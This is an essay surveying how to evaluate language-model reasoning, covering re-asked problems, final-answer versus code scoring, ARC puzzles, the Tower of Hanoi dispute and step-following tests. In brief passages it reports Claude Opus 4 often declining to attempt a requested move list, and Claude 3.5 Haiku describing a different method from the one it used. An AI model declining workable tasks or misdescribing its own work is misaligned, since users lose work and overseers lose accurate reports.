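Yu and colleagues automated the process. They had GPT-4o write a program for each problem and kept only programs that reproduced the original answer. GPT-4o then proposed five new sets of values, and the program computed the new answers. When GPT-4o took the resulting test, reasoning step by step, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 75.7% on the GSM8K problems and from 84.3% to 50.8% on the MATH problems. It got every new version right for 58.8% of the GSM8K problems and 34.3% of the MATH problems.

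Errors in the test caused some of that drop. Human reviewers checked 100 problems from each source and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, often because a quantity that should be positive had become negative or because the program didn't capture the reasoning. If every new answer key for these problems was wrong, the errors could explain about two fifths of each drop.

Hong and colleagues wrote the RV-Bench templates by hand and kept the new numbers about as hard to work with as the old ones. They found smaller drops among strong models. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97.4% of the original MATH problems and 92.5% of the versions with new numbers, while GPT-4o fell from 83.5% to 76.7%. Weaker models' scores generally fell more on the MATH problems. The paper appeared in 2026, but the newest models it tested date from early 2025.

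*VeRA* (2026) reports the scores of 16 models on original and re-asked problems from four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell only on the AIME sets, whose problems are hard and widely circulated. Relative to Beyond-AIME, a control with similarly hard but much less widely used problems, AIME scores fell by 13.2 points, and all 16 models showed the pattern. This suggests that the drop came from earlier exposure to the published AIME problems rather than a general difficulty with new numbers. On fresh problems, then, asking once may give almost the same average score as asking several times.

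Many competition problems can be re-asked in this way. *VAR-MATH* (2025) converted 86 of 100 problems: 37 of 40 from a 2023 contest, 24 of 30 from the 2024 AIME and 25 of 30 from the 2025 AIME. This approach still excludes problems whose difficulty lies in one particular configuration.

Re-asking can also vary the wording, which unit tests cannot do. A model that writes a general program reads the problem once, and the tests change only the inputs. GSM-Symbolic's templates also vary names and other details, and *LPDS* (2026) extended the templates' lists of names and objects to add variation. Re-asking can reveal that a model misreads one phrasing but not another, whereas a single program reflects only the model's reading of one phrasing.

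### Answers that are hard to guess

Evaluators can also strengthen a test by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess. An AIME answer is one of only a thousand possible numbers. The contributor He recalls that every answer in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono has an answer of about 70 digits. The solver must find two primes that meet a list of conditions, use them to compute a limit, and then build the final number from a polynomial that the limit satisfies.

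Models can nevertheless now solve most of these problems. According to He, scores on Tier 4 were close to zero in April 2025 and about 10% by that October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports a score of 98% for the model. Lucky guesses can't explain a score that high when the answers are this long.

But requiring a long answer only rules out lucky guesses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls large or intricate answers a partial defense, because the grader still doesn't check whether the model reached the answer for the right reasons. A model could, for example, extrapolate a pattern from numerical experiments without being able to prove it, and still earn full marks. Scoring final answers also restricts what evaluators can ask. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath uses only problems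 whose answer is an integer or another concrete expression, such as a matrix, because these are easy to grade.

In CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, some final answers are programs. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 main problems from their own research. The physicists avoided answers like 0, 1/2 and π, which are so common in physics that a model might guess them. Most answers are numbers or formulas. If a formula would be too complicated for software to compare reliably, or could take too many equivalent forms, the model has to write a Python function instead. The grader then runs the function on test cases that physicists chose, including edge cases.

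Under the definitions used here, those functions are general programs with unit tests, yet they appear in a benchmark that mostly scores final answers. Zhu and colleagues also separate the reasoning from the code by having the model solve the problem in ordinary text and mathematics first, then put its answer into a code template in a second turn. Yang and colleagues split UTMath into two turns for a similar reason.

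CritPt's formulas matter even more to the dispute, because a formula can cover many instances without being a program. In the benchmark's public example, p is the probability that an operation in a quantum computer goes wrong, and the solver must work out how closely the final state matches the intended one. The answer to one of the easier parts is (1 − 12p/15)², so a model that gives this formula has given an answer for every value of p.

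An evaluator could treat the triangle problem in the same way and ask how many isosceles triangles have perimeter n. The correct formula is ⌈n/2⌉ − ⌊n/4⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If a model counted flat triangles, its formula would be wrong whenever n is divisible by 4, and a few test values would expose the mistake. Asking for a formula keeps the main advantage of a general program without requiring code. But it works only when the rule has a reasonably compact formula, and many of UTMath's sequences may not have one.

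CritPt also remains difficult. In the original experiments, GPT-5 averaged 5.7% on the full problems without tools and 10.6% when it could run code. The highest score now listed on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

### When slips multiply

Supporters of code reasonably object to re-asking because a model that answers many instances has to do the calculation every time and could make a mistake each time. With code, the model only has to write the program once, and the computer then does every calculation correctly.

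Suppose a model has a sound method but an independent 3% chance of slipping on each instance. Its chance of getting all n instances right is 0.97ⁿ, which is 86% for 5 instances but only 54% for 20, so an evaluator who required 20 correct answers would fail the model on nearly half of the problems it knows how to solve. At 68 instances, UTMath's average number of tests, the chance drops to 13%, whereas a correct program would pass all 68.

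The same arithmetic makes the reasoning gaps in Functional MATH harder to interpret. A model that has memorized nothing and has a 75% chance of solving any version of any problem would score 75% on the original problems, but its chance of also getting the three new versions right would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. That relative drop of 58% is about the same as the smallest gap that Srivastava and colleagues reported. A large gap is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the evaluator also knows how often the model makes ordinary mistakes.

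Slips explain only some of the mistakes. On the new MATH versions in RV-Bench, o3-mini's accuracy was 92.5%. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have given five correct answers out of five on about 68% of the problems, but it did so on 82.6%. On the LeetCode problems, its accuracy of 77.6% would predict about 28% under the same assumption, but it got all five right on 61.7%. Its mistakes were concentrated in particular problems, as one would expect if the model had a reliable method for some problems and not for others. Re-asking can detect that difference, and the penalty for slips is smaller than it would be if mistakes were independent.

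Mistakes are spread more evenly in some tests. *FormInv* (2026) tested whether models could judge reworded mathematical statements true or false. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 96.4% of 366 items but had a consistency rate of only 80% across rewordings. The items came from 50 theorems, about seven per theorem, so evenly spread mistakes would leave about 76% of the theorems without an error. The low consistency rate may therefore reflect a few scattered mistakes rather than a failure to understand a fifth of the theorems.

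An evaluator can reduce the penalty by allowing some mistakes. If 18 correct answers out of 20 were enough, the model with the 3% slip rate would pass about 98% of the time. Hong and colleagues include such a measure, which requires the original answer and at least four of the five new ones to be correct. But a rule that fails only on a rare edge case would also pass. A correct program doesn't slip, so an evaluator who scores code can require a perfect score. This is an advantage of code even when the number of instances is the same.

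Giving the model a sandbox, as Cheng and colleagues did, should also prevent most arithmetic slips, but testing the model on 20 instances still takes 20 responses, each possibly with pages of reasoning. A general program takes only one response, and a computer can usually run the tests in seconds.

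## The case that writing a program is a different task

One view is that finding a general procedure, carrying one out and recognizing a pattern are different abilities, and that a model can be good at one and bad at another. A model's program and its final answer could then differ without either being misleading. Supporters and critics of code-output scoring usually assume instead that code scores and final-answer scores measure the same ability, and they disagree about which measures it better.

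In the triangle problem, trying a few side lengths is enough to find the two isosceles triangles with perimeter 10, but it doesn't give a rule to program. Someone who knows the rule can write the program but may still make a mistake when working out the answer for a perimeter of 10,000 by hand.

### Writing the rule or drawing the grid

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*, their report on a competition built around the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule and shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and two attempts to produce the matching output.

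In a simple puzzle of this kind, every colored square might fall to the bottom of its column. If 0 stands for an empty square and other numbers stand for colors, this Python function carries out the rule:

```python
def transform(grid):
    columns = zip(*grid)
    fallen = [sorted(c, key=bool) for c in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*fallen)]
```

A model can solve the puzzle by writing such a function, checking that it reproduces the example pairs, and running it on the new grid. Researchers call this induction. A model can also write out the new grid directly from the examples without stating any rule, which they call transduction. In either case, the grader receives only the grid.

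Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared writing a program with writing the answer directly in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They wrote Python programs for 100 ARC training puzzles and had a language model recombine them into 100,000 new puzzles. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these puzzles, one to write the program behind each puzzle and the other to write the output grid.

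On 400 puzzles that neither copy had trained on, the program writer solved 18.78% and the direct predictor 15.25%. Li and colleagues also combined them, using a program if any reproduced all the examples and the direct prediction otherwise, which solved 26.5%. Since the separate scores add up to about 34%, at most 7.5% of the puzzles were solved by both copies, less than half of either copy's total.

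Two copies of a model might solve different puzzles by chance, so Li and colleagues repeated the training many times from different random starting points. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as each other, as did models that predicted answers directly, but there was no such overlap between the two groups. Programs did better on puzzles that needed exact computation or combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier, perceptual ones. That makes sense, because counting squares takes one line of Python, whereas deciding which scattered squares belong to the same object is easy by eye but awkward to define.

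Neither method was better overall. The scores above come from training puzzles that GPT-4 had described. When the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, direct prediction scored higher, with 13.50% against 11.07% for programs. The methods also had unequal chances, because the program writer could produce 2,048 programs per puzzle and discard those that failed on the examples, while a direct prediction can't be checked this way. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave the wrong output for the new grid.

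The experiment is strong evidence that the two tasks differ for a small model trained to do one or the other. It is weaker evidence about final-answer scoring today, because the direct predictor wrote no reasoning. A current model can work out a rule in words and apply it before submitting a grid, so its final answer may come from induction even though it wrote no code. A model can also produce a correct grid from the wrong rule. Researchers have checked for this by asking models to state their rules for ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles.

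### From Python to English

Jeremy Berman, who has twice set a record on ARC, switched from code to ordinary language. In late 2024, he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write many Python functions for each puzzle and kept improving the best ones. The model scored 14% without this method and 53.6% with it, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the competition.

About ten months later, Berman replaced the Python functions with instructions in plain English. Berman writes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that many rules in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in 2025, would need "unwieldy, brittle code". The model Grok 4 now writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok 4 apply each set to the example grids, and the system scores each set by how many grids it solves correctly. If no set is perfect, the model revises the best five one at a time,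 then writes five more that combine the best ideas so far. The system scored 79.6% on the original puzzles and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

Berman switched from code to English instructions, but these still have to state a general rule that works on every example, so the task is still induction. An evaluator could likewise ask for a general rule without testing whether the model can program.

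However, no computer can run English instructions exactly as written. Berman acknowledges that Python functions had the advantage of always giving the same output for the same input. Another model has to interpret English instructions, and it may make a mistake or fill in a missing step. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence that the instructions were complete. In an interview with the newsletter *Roko's Basilisk*, Berman said that the switch worked because models had become strong enough to reason about such descriptions and verify them.

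Berman's results don't show that English is better than Python, because the model also changed, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the much stronger Grok 4. Chollet and colleagues describe a similar system by Eric Pang that kept Python and built up a library of reusable functions. Both systems won runner-up prizes in 2025. Chollet and colleagues consider the cycle of proposing, checking and revising the main advance of that year, regardless of the language used. One such cycle raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

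The system built by NVARC, the winning team in the 2025 competition, continued to train a neural network on the examples of each new puzzle before predicting the output, a technique called test-time training. It used neither Python nor English rules, and scored 24.03% under tight limits on computing power. The Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network with only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no general training on text, scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

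Chollet and colleagues describe even these networks as programs, since training adjusts their parameters until they solve a particular puzzle. They also describe a reasoning trace as a program in natural language. By that definition, nearly every successful system writes programs, and the difference between induction and transduction mostly disappears. But an evaluator needs a program they can run apart from the model and test on new inputs, and reasoning traces and parameters aren't much use for that.

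Systems that write ordinary code have since returned to the top. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a system by a developer named Land in which several models write programs and an evaluator chooses between their results. In February, the AI company Imbue (2026) described another that repeatedly selects and modifies Python programs. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presented a system in which several AI agents write and test programs separately, then a "refiner" inspects their work and revises the output grids.

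| System | How it produces a grid | Score on ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | Trains a network further on each puzzle | 24.03 |
| Berman, 2025 | Writes English instructions, which a model applies | 29.4 |
| Land, 2026 | Has several models write programs, then selects | 72.9 |
| Frieder, 2026 | Writes programs, then revises the grids | 87.22 |

The table can't show which method is best, because the systems used different models and budgets and were tested on different sets of puzzles. Models also improved quickly in the meantime. Imbue reports that the best score by a model without such a system rose from 54.2% to 84.6% in the first two months of 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December four teams had passed 85% on the competition's private puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%.

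Frieder's system comes closest to the combination that Li and colleagues recommended, although its refiner can inspect the programs as well as replace them. A revised grid doesn't have to be the output of any program, so an evaluator would need to check the grids to see what the refiner added and run the programs to tell whether any of them was right.

### The Tower of Hanoi

ARC separates finding a rule from recognizing a pattern. A dispute that began in June 2025 was about the difference between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. It centered on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

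The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves a large problem by first solving a smaller version of the same one. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

and T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The program, by contrast, is the same length for any number of disks:

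```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They asked the models for the moves rather than a program to generate them. They collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size and replayed the moves in a simulator. A solution didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole response wrong.

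The models solved small puzzles well but failed almost completely on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain level of complexity.

Part of the sharp drop follows from the scoring rule. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks almost never. A constant error rate doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it had got past move 100 with ten.

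Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than discovering one. But if the models already knew the algorithm, a reminder would help little, and the remaining difficulty would be carrying it out.

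To check whether the result was peculiar to the well-known Tower of Hanoi, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap places along a line. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that the models have trouble following a known procedure.

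### A fifteen-disk solution in a few lines

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the experiment had confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, but the models in Apple's main experiments could write at most 64,000. Lawsen therefore asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens.

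This was a very preliminary test. The comment gives no number of attempts and no accuracy for any model, and a footnote says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a strong statistical result. It also acknowledges mistakes in an earlier version, including a wrong assumption about how many moves the models wrote out while reasoning. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Lawsen later called the comment a joke and said it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen explains that it was meant as "obvious satire" but that many readers couldn't tell it from serious work. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, cited this as a reason to dismiss the comment.

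The comment was a joke, but it correctly pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They note that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

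Independent evidence also supports the claim that models can write the program. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi experiment for the essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full solution was too long to work out by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then produce an incorrect list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt the list. Chan considers this good judgment and thinks it explains the shorter traces better than a limit on reasoning does.

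Length can't explain the failures at eight disks, however. Those solutions have 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first illegal move after 40 or 50 moves, which is a different kind of failure from deciding to stop. The most plausible explanation combines the two accounts, with models making mistakes on medium-sized puzzles and often giving up on large ones.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached, so no single response had to be long. Performance still fell sharply at around eight disks. But they ran only ten trials at each size, and their method made the model work out what to do next from the middle of the puzzle, which added another difficulty. Mistakes could still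 accumulate across the stages.

Their River Crossing results show that a long solution isn't necessarily hard to find. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves, but did much worse on puzzles with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has so many solutions that the model can repeat a simple pattern, while the smaller one has few.

### What the short program is evidence of

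Chan and Lawsen take the program as evidence that the models understand the puzzle. The few lines above specify all 32,767 moves and work for any other number of disks. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, and would write a script instead. On this reading, Apple's test underrated the models because it asked them to list the moves themselves, which is work better suited to a computer.

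Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a correct program may come from memory. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software could supply the answers, but the teacher wants to know whether the students understand the method. Writing the program also doesn't show that a model could follow it step by step, which is the ability Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test.

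Both readings can be right, because they concern different abilities. The program is good evidence that a model can state the general solution, but poor evidence that it could have discovered that solution, which textbooks have explained for decades. It is no evidence that the model can carry out the solution unaided. The list of moves tests that, but a model that fails may still know exactly what to do.

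The exam analogy also gives a reason to criticize Apple's test. A teacher who wants to check that students understand integration sets a few short integrals. A question that required a thousand correct steps, with no credit after one mistake, would mostly test care and stamina. A five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, would be closer to a normal exam question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size.

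The two sides disagree less about unfamiliar problems. Shojaee and colleagues accept that letting models write code becomes valuable when the model has to develop a program because none is known. An evaluator could get closer to that case by changing the puzzle's rules. For example, if disks may move only between neighboring pegs, the textbook function produces illegal moves and the shortest solution takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves. The model would then have to do at least some adaptation to write a correct program, unless it had seen this variant too.

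The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case because its program is much shorter than its solution. The difference in length is far smaller for problems such as the scheduling tasks that Amonkar and colleagues scored with and without required code. The whole answer to one of those tasks may be a meeting time or a short itinerary.

### Following steps that someone else supplies

Later experiments have tested execution more directly by giving models the whole procedure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common words a whole number from −99 to 99. The model then gets a list of words and must look up their numbers and keep a running total.

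Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right. But when it had to answer each turn without writing any reasoning, its chance of still having the correct total fell below half within 15 turns. Models without reasoning also became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. In a test of this effect, inserting more wrong totals into the conversation led to more new errors, even in very large models. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem.

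Reasoning also helped models complete much longer lists in a single response. The longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would make about one error every 10,000 steps. The paper applies the same idea to Apple's results. It argues that the models must have had a plan and failed to carry it out, because they began the Tower of Hanoi correctly and stayed on course for many moves.

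A running total is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one way, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. In the puzzle, each move depends on where all the earlier ones left the disks. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In a short example, the model receives two numbers, x and y, and these instructions:

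1. Add x and y to get a.
2. Subtract y from a to get b.
3. Divide b by y to get c.
4. Multiply c by a to get d.
5. Subtract b from d and return the result.

For x = 6 and y = 2, the steps give 8, 6, 3, 24 and finally 18. Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps and gave them to 15 models. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. It fell by a further 24 points when a step could refer to results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the previous step. Many responses skipped steps or never reached an answer.

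Panda and colleagues also checked the steps that models wrote out. They judged each step by the model's own earlier results, so that one mistake didn't make every later step wrong. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. This measure is more informative than the final answer alone, which doesn't show whether a model failed at step 3 or step 94.

These figures understate what the best models could do, because the average includes several small models, two of which did badly at every length, and none of the leading proprietary models were tested. But even Kimi K2.5, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. The test also measures arithmetic as well as the ability to follow steps, since repeated multiplication and division can produce very awkward numbers, and answers had to be correct to three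 decimal places.

The same problems would be trivial under code-output scoring because the instructions already specify the whole program. A model would only have to copy them into Python, one line per step. A model that scored 20% by hand might well score close to 100% with code. Both scores would be accurate, but the higher one would measure transcription rather than the ability to follow a procedure unaided.

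Supplying a procedure can also help one model and not another. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models the same written procedures for solving scientific problems. The procedures raised the share of main problems solved by 6.26 percentage points for the model with 27 billion parameters, but didn't raise it for the one with 9 billion. The researchers call this an abstraction–execution gap, because the smaller model couldn't reliably turn general instructions into concrete steps.

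*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models learn to describe algorithms and to execute them as two separate skills. As evidence, it reports that Llama 2 7B represents instructions and calculations in different regions of its internal activity. It concludes that knowing a procedure can't fix a model's faulty calculations. That conclusion goes too far, because one small model from 2023 is a narrow basis for a claim about all language models, and separate regions could still influence each other. Reasoning models can add up much longer lists, which suggests that writing out the steps does help a model use what it knows.

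Models can also carry out a procedure that they can't describe. In Anthropic's addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one method and described another. The direct predictors that Li and colleagues trained solved puzzles without stating any rule. Failures therefore occur in both directions. This is better evidence for separate abilities than a one-way gap, which might only mean that one task is harder.

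Separate abilities can still be correlated. Students who are good at algebra are often good at geometry, and one overall score may describe them well enough. Li and colleagues compared which puzzles two kinds of model solved, so their results don't show whether models that write better programs are usually also better at direct prediction. If they are, an evaluator could rank models by either score, even though the tasks differ.

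Models that are equally good at writing a program can differ in how many steps they can execute themselves. Lawsen reported that Gemini 2.5 and other models wrote the Tower of Hanoi program with very high accuracy, and GPT-5 could presumably write it too. The two would score about the same on a test that asked for the program, but GPT-5 could keep a running total for 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

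## How often the final answer misjudges the reasoning

People who argue for requiring code assume that scoring final answers often misjudges the reasoning behind them. A model can reason badly and still reach the right answer, or reason well and get the answer wrong. Recent studies that checked the reasoning behind correct answers found faults in from about 1% to a third of them, depending largely on what counted as a fault.

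### Right answers to hard physics questions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that current models still often get wrong. Each selected question requires several steps of physical reasoning and has an answer that must match the key exactly, which makes guessing harder. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

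The final answer was right in 154 solutions and wrong in 83. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning, but only 2 (about 1%) lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight of the other 22, the model made the error while exploring an approach or repaired it before the end. In seven, the error was in a side remark that the answer didn't depend on, and in the remaining seven, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake that didn't affect what the question asked for.

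In the two remaining cases, the language model reached the correct answer by luck. One question asked which group of quantities in a model of a violin changes when the player fits a mute, and whether the last quantity in the group goes up or down. The language model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the last quantity was the resonance frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many solutions of an equation, called eigenvalues, lie below 14. The language model wrongly argued that all the nonzero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, and counted the eigenvalue zero and one such pair. The two values in the supposed pair differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

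These figures depend on how the annotators defined an error. They looked for the first step that stated something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier work. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count as an error, but a false statement made along the way did. An unjustified statement counted only if it was false.

Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models. On solutions that both groups had labeled, they agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

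The count of 24 correct solutions without a valid argument is uncertain, and the lead author had to decide 16 of those labels. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers were available during labeling, which may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss. GPT-5.5 also judged some of its own work. But even if the true count were five times as high, it would be only about 6% of the correct solutions.

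Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound. They corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions in the main study. On those questions, a model that reasoned well could have been marked wrong under the original key.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

Final answers are a less reliable guide to reasoning when a puzzle has a hidden rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles that covers 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". For each of the 480 test grids, the models had to give both the output grid and the rule in plain English. In the main comparison, they could also run Python.

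The rules fell into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle color in a row. The models received colors as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and gave the right color, but it didn't use the colors' positions in the row.

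About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or failing rule, compared with about 7% of the correct grids drawn by people. The human figure is less certain, because 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People saw the grids as pictures, so they couldn't have used the numbers that encode colors as a shortcut.

The reverse mismatch also occurred. Nearly 30% of Claude's wrong grids came with the intended rule, compared with about 9% of o3's. Combining the percentages that Beger and colleagues report gives the following picture, as shares of all 480 grids:

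| Model | Correct grid (%) | Correct grid without the intended rule (%) | Wrong grid with the intended rule (%) | Intended rule, whatever the grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 21 | 2 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 17 | 2 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 10 | 13 | 57 |

o3 scored 21 points higher than Claude when only the grids were graded, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. An evaluator looking only at the final answers would have wrongly concluded that o3 understood the concepts better.

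Some of Claude's lost marks came from formatting. In a run without Python, its score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids in other layouts, such as rows with extra brackets. When the models received the puzzles as images, perception errors caused many more failures. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the images but drew the correct grid for 29.2%, and the corresponding figures for Gemini were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

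It is debatable whether an unintended rule is bad reasoning, because the rule fits all the examples and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. Only 6% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that failed on the examples. Classifying the rules also took judgment. Four annotators independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 85% on average, for a kappa of 0.70 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect).

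A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested models more thoroughly on each puzzle but didn't ask them for rules. It used 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in the original. It tested only models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

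Nearly two thirds of Qwen's correct grids therefore came from puzzles in which it got at least one other grid wrong. This makes one correct grid weak evidence that a model can apply the rule reliably. It doesn't show how often the model had the wrong rule, because some of the failures must be slips in drawing the grid. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency, because for 69% of the puzzles, every grid was solved by at least one of the models.

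### Wrong answers from mostly sound work

The physics annotators found a reasoning error in all 83 wrong answers. Their rule made this almost inevitable, because even an arithmetic slip counts as a reasoning error. Readers have to separate slips from misunderstandings to find out how often a model fails despite having the right method.

For *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 templates that generate engineering problems together with every intermediate value in a worked solution, then gave 15 versions of each to 11 models. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models. They classified each answer by its most serious error, using a list that ran from invented facts down to calculation errors.

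Calculation errors were the largest category, accounting for most of the wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. They were also the most common type for the weaker gpt-oss-20b. Conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula, were less common on easy problems than on harder ones. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91.

Many wrong answers contained much correct work, which final-answer scoring does not credit. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models included 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate values, while coincidence could account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these answers included every intermediate value.

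For the strongest models, the effect on the overall score is small. The top five lost 231 points over 11,250 responses, or about 2%. Of those points, 71 were lost because the response had no readable final answer, and 38 because an answer within 0.2% of the correct value didn't have the digits the question asked for. Together, these two causes account for nearly half of the lost points, or about 1% of all points.

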